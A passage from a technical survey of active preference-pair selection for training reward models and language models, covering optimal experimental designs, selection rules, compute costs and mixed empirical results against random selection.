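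However, a smaller gap can make a comparison more informative if the pair was too obvious to begin with. If the gap shrinks from 4 to 2, the information rises from 0.28 to 0.42. Some narrowing may therefore help early in training, before further narrowing reduces the information.

How much the lost information matters depends on where the developer will use the reward model. On new pairs from the same, more consistent model, an error in the weights does less damage because it is multiplied by a smaller z. This offsets the larger error in the weights, so with the same number of labels, the standard error of a predicted gap stays about the same while the gap itself halves. An estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.3 becomes an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. The reward model will get the order wrong more often, but each mistake will do half as much harm. If the reward model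 must also score responses unlike those in the labeled pairs, a smaller z won't offset the larger error in the weights on those responses.

Responses can improve without becoming more alike, however. A model might learn to write several good answers that take quite different approaches. Pairs of these answers would be close in value but far apart in features, which would make them very useful for learning trade-offs. Meta's labelers gave more "negligibly better" ratings as Llama 2 improved. This could have happened because the responses became more alike, or because they became closer in value while still differing in features. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure only how close the responses seemed in value.

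Han and colleagues point out that when a prompt's candidate responses have nearly identical features, a reward model can't learn some directions in feature space, however many comparisons labelers make. They propose generating many candidates and labeling only a few well-chosen pairs, since generating responses is much cheaper than labeling them.

### What D-, A- and G-optimal designs protect

To compare two sets of pairs, a developer has to reduce the matrix M to a single number. Statisticians have several standard ways to do this, each named after a letter.

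A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M. The weights consistent with the labels form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a larger determinant makes its volume smaller, which reduces uncertainty about all the weights jointly. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the weights' variances, and so minimises their average variance. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predicted gaps the developer cares about, so it focuses on the pair with the least certain prediction.

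They can lead to different choices. Suppose a developer has to choose between two batches of pairs. The first gives 100 units of information about accuracy and 1 about clarity, and the second gives 9 about each.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors of the two weights | 0.1 and 1 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Determinant of M (D: higher is better) | 100 | 81 |
| Sum of variances (A: lower is better) | 1.01 | 0.22 |
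| Largest variance for a one-unit difference in one feature (G: lower is better) | 1 | 0.11 |

The first batch scores better under D-optimality, since very precise knowledge of accuracy makes up for poor knowledge of clarity. The second scores better under the other two criteria. However, the ranking by determinant stays the same if someone rescales a feature, say from 0–1 to 0–100, whereas the sum of variances depends on the units. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality because A-optimality requires inverting M and G-optimality requires a list of the pairs to predict.

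Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same division of labels among pairs is optimal for both D and G if the developer can divide the labels in any proportions and every label is equally noisy. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues extend the theorem from single feature vectors to lists of responses. They leave p(1 − p) out of the matrix, so they can compute the design before collecting any labels. When the matrix includes p(1 − p), the equivalence holds only if one also multiplies the variance of each predicted gap by p(1 − p).

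Mukherjee and colleagues also give an example in which only one question in a pool of L has an answer that reveals a particular feature. Random selection picks that question about once in every L labels, so the number of labels needed grows with the size of the pool. Their design gives the question a fixed share of the labels, however large the pool is.

Scheid and colleagues use a similar design and measure the reward lost on the worst prompt when the fitted model picks the response. With k features and T labels, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to k/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no other way of choosing pairs can guarantee a faster rate. The upper and lower bounds share this rate, but their constants are far apart, at 30 and about 0.0017. Both results require at least k² labels. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, that would be 16.8 million, about twelve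 times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. These results support spreading labels over different directions, but a developer cannot use them to work out how many labels a project of realistic size would need.

### How many labels it takes to order every pair

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimal designs account for how uncertain a predicted gap is but not how far it is from zero. A G-optimal design would prioritize a pair with a gap of 3 and a margin of error of 1 over one with a gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, because the first margin is wider, even though the first pair's order is already clear.

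Their own goal is to predict the better response correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let m be the share of labels that each pair receives, and M(m) the resulting information per label. The difficulty of a pool is

ρ* = min over m of the max over pairs of zᵀM(m)⁻¹z / (w·z)².

The numerator is the variance of a predicted gap, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. The ratio is high for pairs whose order is hard to establish, and the best way to divide labels among pairs minimizes the highest ratio. Zhao and Jun prove that their algorithm orders the whole pool correctly after a number of labels whose leading term is ρ* times logarithmic factors. They call the bound instance-dependent because it depends on the actual gaps in the pool, while earlier bounds covered only the worst case.

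The paper compares a simpler, greedy version of the method with a G-optimal rule on a pool where each pair depends on its own weight and every gap is 1 except one small gap, g. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs k/g² labels for k pairs, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one requires. The greedy rule needs k + 1/g². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

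Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that meets the same goal. If no gap exceeds B, the leading term is within a factor of 1/(8σ(B)(1 − σ(B))) of that lower bound, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor is 2.8 when B is 3 and 19 when B is 5.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The features must be known, and the true gap must be a weighted sum of them.
- Labelers must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and repeated labels on a pair must be independent.
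- No pair in the pool may be an exact tie.
- The developer must know in advance how small p(1 − p) can get.

The bound has other terms, including a large one from the algorithm's initial warm-up. By Zhao and Jun's formula, the warm-up would take more than a million labels with just ten features and a 5% chance of failure. The greedy version has no warm-up, but it doesn't have the same general guarantee.

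I would be wary of the goal as well as the numbers.

Ranking two responses whose rewards differ by 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels, and ranking them wrongly loses 0.01 of reward. Zhao and Jun are right that a reward model should do more than find the best response, since confusing the second-best with the third is also an error, but a developer can weight such errors by how much reward they lose. If every feature difference in the pool halves, ρ* roughly quadruples, because the variances stay about the same while the squared gaps fall to a quarter. A developer who insisted on ordering every pair would therefore need more labels as the model improved, to make distinctions that mattered less.

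### Designs aimed at the final policy

Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model that developers train with it. Han and colleagues study that language model, or policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. They train it with DPO and measure how far its value falls below that of the best possible policy. Value is the expected reward minus the drift penalty, whose strength is τ.

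This loss equals τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the best one. When the weights are nearly right, the divergence is about ½eᵀCe, where e is the error in the weights and C is the covariance matrix of the response features under the best policy. An error in a direction where responses hardly vary therefore does little harm. The size of e depends on the labeled pairs. If S is the average of zzᵀ over the chosen pairs, the covariance of e after n labels shrinks roughly in proportion to S⁻¹/n. Putting these together, the expected loss is proportional to

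trace(CS⁻¹)/n.

Han and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for DPO. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over a prior distribution for the weights, for any way of training on the same pairs. The best design is therefore the one with the smallest trace.

Suppose there are two directions, and C is 4 in the first and 0.04 in the second. Each pair gives information about only one direction and has a feature difference of length 1. If a share q of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is 4/q + 0.04/(1 − q). An equal split, which is D-, A- and G-optimal here, gives 8.08. The best split puts 91% of the labels on the first direction and gives 4.84, so the same number of labels produces a policy with 40% less expected loss.

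C depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the starting policy instead and prove that the resulting design is nearly optimal if the starting weights are close enough to the best ones, though they don't specify numerically how close the weights must be.

The matrix S leaves out p(1 − p). The proof assumes bounded rewards, which keep p(1 − p) above some minimum, and absorbs this factor into the constants, so the criterion cannot penalise pairs for being too obvious. In the one-weight case, it would always favour the widest pair available, even one with a gap of 6, which gives a fifth of the information of a pair with a gap of 2.4. For linear scores, the constant in the upper bound also grows with the number of learnable directions. With thousands of directions, the two bounds are thousands of times apart, so the proof does not guarantee that halving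 the trace will produce a better policy.

One of the assumptions is that, for any given direction, every prompt has two candidate responses that differ noticeably along it. Eight responses to a prompt can differ in at most seven independent directions, so a generated pool of ordinary size cannot satisfy this assumption for a model with thousands of weights. An appendix instead applies the condition to all possible responses to a prompt, which makes it easier to meet.

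*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model generates pairs instead of selecting them from a pool. Some of the time, the current model generates both responses as usual. The rest of the time, one response comes from a version of the model tilted towards its own implied reward r, with probabilities proportional to πeʳ, and the other from a version tilted away from it, with probabilities proportional to πe⁻ʳ.

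This mixture compensates for the lower information in the outcomes of lopsided pairs by drawing those pairs more often. For a fixed prompt, it multiplies a pair's chance under ordinary sampling by a factor proportional to 2 + eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ, which equals 1/(p(1 − p)), where d is the predicted gap. This factor is 5.5 times as large for a pair with a predicted gap of 3 as for an even pair. When the model's predictions are right, p(1 − p) cancels from the average information matrix, leaving the average of zzᵀ under ordinary sampling. That average is proportional to C at the best policy, so the labels give the most information in the directions where errors do the most harm.

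The same cancellation improves the direction of training. DPO's update on a pair depends on σ(Δ) − σ(d), which is roughly p(1 − p)(Δ − d), whereas the slope of the policy's true value depends on Δ − d. With ordinary sampling, the update and the slope can point in different directions, but under the theoretical version of PILAF they agree, apart from a second-order error.

Feng and colleagues prove that, with their sampling, the final loss shrinks in proportion to the number of weights divided by the number of labels, whatever the true reward. They call this sampling optimal but do not show that other designs must do worse. In the two-direction example, matching the information to C means putting 99% of the labels on the first direction. The trace is then 8.08, the same as for an equal split and well above the minimum of 4.84. Matching equalises the loss from the two directions, but minimising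 the total loss requires a less extreme split. This example holds the length of the feature differences fixed, which PILAF does not, so it shows only that matching is not optimal in general.

The practical version of PILAF also departs from the theory. It uses the tilted versions exactly half the time and applies the tilt one token at a time, because the exact probabilities take a lot of compute to calculate. PILAF has no effect in the first round of training because the current model and the starting model are then identical, so the implied reward is zero for every response and the tilted versions are the same as the original. Han and colleagues' design can choose pairs even in that round, since it needs only the responses' features and the starting model's probabilities.

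## Rules for picking the next pair

To use Fisher information to pick the next pair, a developer has to turn it into a score for unlabeled pairs. Developers can also use several other scores, which can lead to completely different choices.

### The selection loop

Active selection repeats five steps:

1. One or more language models write candidate responses to a set of prompts.
2. The developer pairs up the responses to form the candidate pool.
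3. A selection rule scores the pairs, usually with the help of the current reward model.
4. Labelers judge the pairs that the rule picks.
5. The developer retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and starts again.

The way a developer builds the pool limits what a rule can do. Shen and colleagues draw 500 prompts per round with ten responses each, which makes 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a rule may draw its whole batch from a few of the prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects up to 30 responses per prompt from 30 open-weight models, which makes up to 435 possible pairs, and labels exactly one pair per prompt, so its rules choose which responses to compare but not which prompts to label.

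A pool of five pairs is enough to show how the rules differ. The reward model has two weights, currently estimated at (1, 0). The errors in the two weights are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Pair | Feature difference z | Predicted gap | First response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B | (2.4, 0) | 2.4 | 91.7% |
| C | (0, 2) | 0 | 50% |
| D | (5, 0) | 5 | 99.3% |
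| E | (1, 1) | 1 | 73.1% |

### Rules that need only a prediction

Predictive entropy measures how unsure the reward model is about the outcome:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is highest at p = 0.5, so the rule picks C and then A. But A is a pair of near-duplicates, and one label on C gives 400 times as much information about the weights as one label on A.

The largest-gap rule picks the pair with the largest predicted gap, |w·z|. Entropy falls as the gap grows, so this rule always ranks pairs from lowest entropy to highest. It picks pair D, where the reward model already predicts that 993 out of 1,000 labels will favour the first response.

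Some developers want a dataset for training a language model more than they want an accurate reward model. For that purpose, Melikidze and colleagues propose rules based on the "delta learning hypothesis" of Geng and colleagues (2025) that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. One of these rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible given the uncertainty in the scores. If two pairs have the same predicted gap, it picks the less certain one.

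### Rules that use uncertainty about the weights

Ensemble disagreement picks the pair on which the predictions of several reward models vary most. These can be separate models or small output layers ("heads") on one shared model. The original RLHF work of 2017 selected pairs this way. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) reports that the developers of the 2017 method found it made performance worse on some tasks.

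Which pair an ensemble disagrees on most depends on the prediction the developer compares. With a large ensemble that matches the uncertainty in the example, the predicted gap varies most on D, with a standard deviation of 5. But the predicted win probability varies most on C, because most members agree that the first response in D is almost certain to win.

A rule that measures uncertainty for each response separately, rather than for the pair, can also pick near-duplicates for labeling. InfoMax, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues test, puts upper and lower bounds on each response's score and picks the pair with the widest range of possible win probabilities. Suppose two nearly identical responses have scores that could each be off by 1 in either direction. The bounds allow a gap anywhere from −2 to 2, or a win probability from 12% to 88%. But each ensemble member scores the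 two responses almost equally, so the members' predictions for the pair barely differ.

Expected information gain, also known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), separates doubt about the weights from randomness in the labels. It is

H(average p) − average H(p),

where H is the entropy formula above and both averages run over plausible weights. Suppose two reward models give the first response a 90% and a 10% chance of winning. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is what a label would teach the developer on average. If both models predicted 50%, the label would be just as random and would teach nothing.

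Developers approximate the averages by sampling model parameters. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), earlier work applied the rule only to small models, such as linear ones. The paper introduces a way to sample the parameters of neural reward models.

The greedy rule that Zhao and Jun propose looks for pairs whose order is still unsettled. It draws a confidence interval around each predicted gap and scores the pair by

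half the interval's width − |predicted gap|.

A positive score means that the interval includes zero, so either response could be the better one.

The table gives each rule's scores for the five pairs. The last row is the D-optimal gain, p(1 − p)|z|², explained below.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.998 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.84 | C |
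| Largest predicted gap | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | D |
| Disagreement about the gap (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2 | 5 | 1.4 | D |
| Disagreement about the win probability (standard deviation) | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.24 | C |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.002 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.20 | D |
| Unsettled order (95% interval) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 | D |
| D-optimal gain | 0.0025 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.39 | C |

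Expected information gain and the D-optimal rule have closely related goals, but they rate D differently because the D-optimal gain treats the current weights as exact when it calculates p. This makes the label for D look almost certain. With a standard deviation of 1, however, there is a 16% chance that the first weight is negative and the second response in D is better. One label in favour of the first response would cut that chance to about 3%. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the sign would no longer be in doubt and expected information gain would pick C too.

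Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, chooses responses instead of scoring pairs. The developer draws one set of plausible weights and picks the response that scores highest under them, then draws a second set and picks the opponent the same way. Suppose a prompt has three responses with features (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A draw of (1.4, 0.3) gives scores of 2.8, 0.6 and 0, and a draw of (0.2, 0.9) gives 0.4, 1.8 and 0. The labeler then compares the first response with the second, either of which might be the best.

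This is a good way to find the best response, but it tends to pair strong responses with each other. Melikidze and colleagues therefore also reverse one of the draws, so that the opponent is the response with the lowest score. In the example, the labeler would compare (2, 0) with (0, 0). Cercola and colleagues keep the first step but choose the opponent by a weighted mix of scores for its strength and for the uncertainty of the outcome.

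### Greedy D-optimal selection, worked by hand

Trying every possible batch to find the one that maximises the determinant of the information matrix M would take too long, so the greedy rule adds one pair at a time. Labeling a pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z,

and the rule picks the pair for which the second term, the gain, is largest. For a neural reward model, z is the difference between the two responses' features in the last layer. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, do the same for DPO, using the last layer of the language model itself.

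In the example, M starts as the identity matrix, which represents a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. The gain is then p(1 − p)|z|². For B this is 0.076 × 5.76 = 0.44, and for C it is 0.25 × 4 = 1.

| Pair | p(1 − p) | Gain at the start | Gain after C | Gain after C twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.249 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.076 | 0.439 | 0.439 | **0.439** |
| C | 0.250 | **1.000** | **0.500** | 0.333 |
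| D | 0.007 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| E | 0.197 | 0.393 | 0.295 | 0.262 |

The first pick is C, which raises the second diagonal entry of M from 1 to 2. That halves the gain from another label on C. It also reduces the gain from E to 0.197 × (1 + ½) = 0.295, because E gives information about both weights. C still has the largest gain, so the rule picks it again and the entry rises to 3. A third label on C would add only 0.333, so the rule picks B next.

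The determinant after these three labels is 3 × 1.439 = 4.32, and no other batch of three gives a larger one. If labelers may judge each pair only once, the rule picks C, B and E instead, and the determinant is 3.55. Repeating C is worthwhile only if the second label is independent of the first.

### Choosing a whole batch

Labelers usually work in parallel, so the developer has to choose many pairs before seeing any of their labels. The simplest method takes the pairs with the highest scores. It works badly when the pool contains several versions of one pair, since they all have the same score and the method takes them all. The greedy D-optimal rule avoids this because each pick lowers the gain from similar pairs.

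Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a guarantee for greedy selection. A greedy batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. Their algorithm also stops early, once the determinant is as high as it would be if labelers had judged every candidate once. By that standard, the five-pair pool needs only three labels, because judging all five pairs once gives a determinant of 3.93 and the greedy batch reaches 4.32. (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave p(1 − p) out of their matrix, which would change the picks.)

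Shen and colleagues use a faster shortcut. They start from a matrix that includes the whole pool, calculate how much the determinant depends on each pair, and take the pairs with the highest values. In the five-pair pool this gives C, B and E, the same pairs the greedy rule chooses when repeats aren't allowed.

But the shortcut can fail when one kind of pair is common. Suppose the pool contains ten copies of C. Each copy then matters little to the full matrix, because the other nine provide the same information, and the top three pairs become B, E and D. Their determinant is 2.12, less than half of what the greedy rule achieves, because the batch contains no copy of C. Shen and colleagues also describe a random version that draws pairs in proportion to their values. It would draw a copy of C about two times in three.

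The determinant is zero for every batch with fewer pairs than features, so the rule also needs a starting matrix, which can come from a prior or earlier labels.

Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 labels per round. Their D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues let the batch size vary, collecting candidates until the determinant has grown by a set factor and only then choosing pairs and asking for labels. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

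### The cold start

Before there are any labels, a reward model with all its weights at zero predicts 50% for every pair, so entropy and the largest-gap rule score every pair the same. The D-optimal gain becomes |z|²/4, so that rule picks the pair with the largest feature difference. In the example, it would pick D first, with a gain of 6.25, ahead of B at 1.44 and C at 1.

A poor early estimate can be worse than none. Suppose the true first weight is 0.2 but the current estimate is still 1. The real gap in D is then 1, and a label on D gives 4.9 units of information, about thirty times as much as the rule calculates. The rule doesn't select D, the best pair in the pool, because the estimate makes its outcome seem more predictable than it is.

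One remedy is to begin with a batch that doesn't depend on the weights, as Zhao and Jun do by using a G-optimal design for their warm-up. Another is to use a rule that allows for uncertainty about the weights, such as expected information gain or posterior sampling. Melikidze and colleagues start from an empty dataset with an ensemble. Neither remedy helps if the features are poor, and Shen and colleagues warn that last-layer selection depends on informative features.

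### Comparing responses to different prompts

Pairing responses to different prompts makes the pool far larger. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts form about 12.5 million such pairs, from which Shen and colleagues sample 20,000 for the rules to score. These pairs made learning more efficient in most of their experiments, most of all for the entropy rule. This is probably because two responses with equal scores differ more in their features when they answer different prompts, so the rule picks fewer near-duplicates like A.

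The labels in those experiments came from an existing reward model, whose scores can be compared for any two responses. A human labeler would have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons make sense only if all responses share one scale of value. They expect this to hold at least when two prompts differ only by a word that doesn't change the meaning.

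Standard DPO cannot use these labels directly, because the prompt term in its reward formula no longer cancels.

### Fixed and updated designs

Scheid and colleagues choose every pair before any labels arrive. They use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which works step by step, to calculate the best share of labels for each pair. They fit the reward model once, at the end. They argue that waiting for a label before choosing the next pair is unrealistic with human labelers, and suggest choosing pairs in batches as a compromise.

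A fixed design that leaves out the p(1 − p) term would give half the labels in the five-pair pool to C and half to D. If the true weights are (1, 0), a label on D gives only 38% as much information about the first weight as a label on B. If the first weight is 0.2, a label on D gives 3.6 times as much as one on B, so D is the better choice.

Updating the weights after every label can change which pair is picked next, even in this small example. Suppose a labeler judges C and the developer refits the weights. The second weight moves to 0.52 or −0.52, depending on the label, so the two possible labels for C are no longer equally likely. The gain from repeating C falls to 0.435, just below the 0.439 for B. The rule with updated weights therefore picks B second, whichever response the labeler chose, while the rule with fixed weights picks C again.

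Updating also makes the statistics harder, because earlier labels influence which pairs come later. The confidence bound that Zhao and Jun use does not allow this dependence, so their main algorithm ends by collecting a new label for every pair it selected after the warm-up and fitting the final weights to the new labels alone. This doubles the number of labels collected after the warm-up.

Fixed designs can only be computed when the whole pool is available in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a good result on every prompt if prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must choose a pair from each before seeing the next. A later prompt may depend on a feature that the developer had no chance to compare in the earlier ones.

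Kveton and colleagues consider a developer who already has the labels but can train on only some of them. The developer can use the same D-optimal rule to pick a subset, and the existing labels provide better estimates of p.

### What each rule costs to compute

Let N be the number of pairs in the pool, k the number of last-layer features and m the number of ensemble members or sampled weights. The compute estimates below are for a developer who has already run the responses through the large model and stored their features.

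| Rule | Approximate work per round |
|---|---|
| Entropy or largest gap | One score per response and one subtraction per pair |
| Ensemble disagreement | m scores per response, plus training m heads |
| Expected information gain | m predictions per pair; 2ᵇ possible outcomes to consider for a batch of b pairs |
| Posterior sampling | k³ to factor the matrix, then k² per draw |
| Unsettled order | k³ to invert the matrix, then Nk² for the intervals |
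| Greedy D-optimal | k³ to invert the matrix, Nk² for the first pick and Nk for each later one |
| Fixed D-optimal | Repeated passes over the pool, but only once for the whole project |

With 20,000 pairs and 4,096 features, the first D-optimal pick takes about 340 billion multiplications, and the next 499 picks together take about 41 billion. A modern graphics processor can do all 500 picks in seconds.

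Calculating uncertainty over all of a network's parameters requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. For the 70-million-parameter model that Cercola and colleagues fine-tune, this matrix would have 4.9 quadrillion entries. They calculate uncertainty only for the last layer, which has about 512 parameters and needs 262,144 entries. Gaussian processes, an older way to model preferences, avoid this matrix, but their computing time grows with the cube of the number of labels.

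Generating responses and retraining usually take more compute than selecting the pairs. Shen and colleagues need only a few minutes to retrain on 10,000 labels, because they keep the language model fixed and train a small network on its features. Melikidze and colleagues generate 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total, of which labelers would see at most 120,000. They describe the compute this requires as substantial and suggest choosing which models to query before generating responses.

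## Does selecting pairs beat choosing them at random?

Results from experiments on language models are mixed. The D-optimal rule and some close relatives have beaten random selection in the tests that included them. Rules that select pairs with uncertain outcomes or wide predicted gaps have improved results in some experiments and worsened them in others. Most of these experiments used another model instead of human labelers.

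Researchers have tried active selection since the beginning of RLHF. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose comparison pairs from simulated robots and Atari games. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports that this method made better use of the labels in about three quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving then tried a similar rule on text.

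### A test on labels from people

Gleave and Irving used pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had already compared for an earlier project. They trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on 4,096 labels, picking each pair from 16 random ones by predictive entropy, ensemble disagreement or Thompson sampling. Over five training runs, none of these methods produced a model that predicted people's choices on new pairs significantly better than one trained on randomly selected pairs.

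To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as a labeler whose choice probabilities they knew exactly. This let them compare the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error, and the correlation was 0.36 at best. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Predictive entropy has a different weakness, since it also picks pairs on which people are evenly split.

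They also warn that a pool of existing pairs may hide some of the benefit of active selection, because newly generated pairs could be more informative. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, later reported high performance with far fewer labels, but it improved only the reward model, not the language model.

### D-optimal selection and its relatives

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of rules for choosing pairs to train a reward model. They tested eight on Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Existing reward models supplied the labels.

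Shen and colleagues tested each new reward model on 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. They measured how closely its ranking of the responses matched the ranking by the model that supplied the labels, and how highly that labeling model scored the new model's top-ranked response. Two versions of the D-optimal rule, one that counted the information from earlier batches and one that considered only the new batch, did best on both measures and varied least over five runs. The entropy and largest-gap rules did worse and were less stable. The paper shows these results as curves and does not say how many labels the D-optimal rule saved.

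The experiment suits the D-optimal rule because the language model stays fixed, which is close to what the theory assumes. It doesn't go beyond the reward model, so it can't show whether a language model trained on the selected labels would be better.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) tests a similar rule on the language model itself. It calculates how each response's implied reward changes with the model's parameters and uses the difference between the two results as z. It then picks pairs whose z points in directions earlier labels have not covered. This rule is the D-optimal gain without the factor p(1 − p). The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarise Reddit posts and to write long answers to questions. In each round they generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and labeled 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs.

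The resulting models earned higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs, although in one setting the methods performed almost equally by the last round. The researchers say that selection methods tend to differ less with larger models, so the benefit may be smaller for developers of much larger ones. Public reward models, trained on human preferences, supplied the labels and scored the results.

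In a side experiment, *ActiveDPO* fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. Pairs selected for one generation of a model may therefore be a poor choice for the next.

### Designs aimed at the final model

Han and colleagues' design chooses pairs to minimise the expected loss of the final policy. They first tested it on artificial data that satisfied their assumptions. With 12 features and 16 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, its loss was 4–44% lower than that of Mukherjee and colleagues' design and 58–61% lower than that of *ActiveDPO*. However, they ran *ActiveDPO* in a single batch, so it could not update between rounds as it was designed to.

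Drawing both responses according to the starting model's own probabilities, as developers do when they simply sample two responses, did worse than choosing uniformly among the candidates. When the starting model strongly favours a few responses, the same ones keep coming up and the labels provide little information about the rest.

For a more realistic test, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of people. In one version (80 independent runs), they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and labeled one pair per prompt. In the other (30 runs), they picked 175 prompts out of 1,000. The baseline took the first two responses or the first 175 prompts, which is equivalent to choosing at random because the responses and prompts were themselves random samples. In both versions, their design achieved a better trade-off than the baseline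 between positive sentiment and drift from the starting model.

Han and colleagues' largest experiment used 160,800 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data to train Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with the ones people had originally preferred. Models trained on the selected pairs won more often at all three sampling temperatures and every labeling budget they tested. They plot the win rates but don't give the numbers in the text.

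This experiment is weaker evidence because its baseline took the first pairs in the file instead of a random sample. If the file groups helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, the first half would have a different mix from the whole, and any method that sampled from the entire file would have an advantage. The budgets shown were also large, at 50% and 60% of the pool. At 60%, the two training sets must share at least a third of their pairs, which limits how much they can differ. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so its standard error could be up to 2.2 percentage points.

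### Google DeepMind's tenfold gain

The largest reported gain comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, their method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match standard RLHF with 200,000. They simulated each choice by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model, using scores from a reward model that was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

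Pair selection explains only part of the gain. The standard method collected all its labels on responses from the starting model, while the new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. The new method also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped the language model's performance from collapsing partway through training.

A third method in the study allows a closer test of selection because it shares the full method's continual updates and constant, but labels two responses picked at random from sixteen. The full method labels the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. Asghari and colleagues' plot shows a higher win rate for the full method, and they call the benefit of choosing pairs this way enormous. They don't state how many labels this selection saved by itself.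 The two methods' reward models also differ slightly, though the researchers report that giving the other methods a larger output network did not help.

One of their examples suggests where the benefit comes from. A prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and comparing these gives no useful information. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection will often pick pairs like the first when a model gives short, consistent answers. However, skipping uninformative pairs can reduce the number of labels only by the share those pairs would have used. If half of random pairs are uninformative, skipping them halves the number of labels needed, and a tenfold reduction from this alone would require 90% to be uninformative.

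Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain at one million choices by extending two fitted curves. They extend the curve for standard RLHF to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they used. This projection is much weaker evidence than the tenfold gain, which they measured.

### A test that favoured random selection

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained keeps generating new responses for labeling. Their rule first selects the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the model's own implied reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following.

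All the labels came from models. Three were reward models: the old and weak DeBERTa, the much stronger Skywork, and Beaver, which specialises in safety. The other three were GPT-5 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Oh et al. measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of its starting version. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether the model had lost general ability. Each figure is an average over three runs.

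| Task and source of labels | Model | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Benchmark change in points: random | Benchmark change in points: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
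| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

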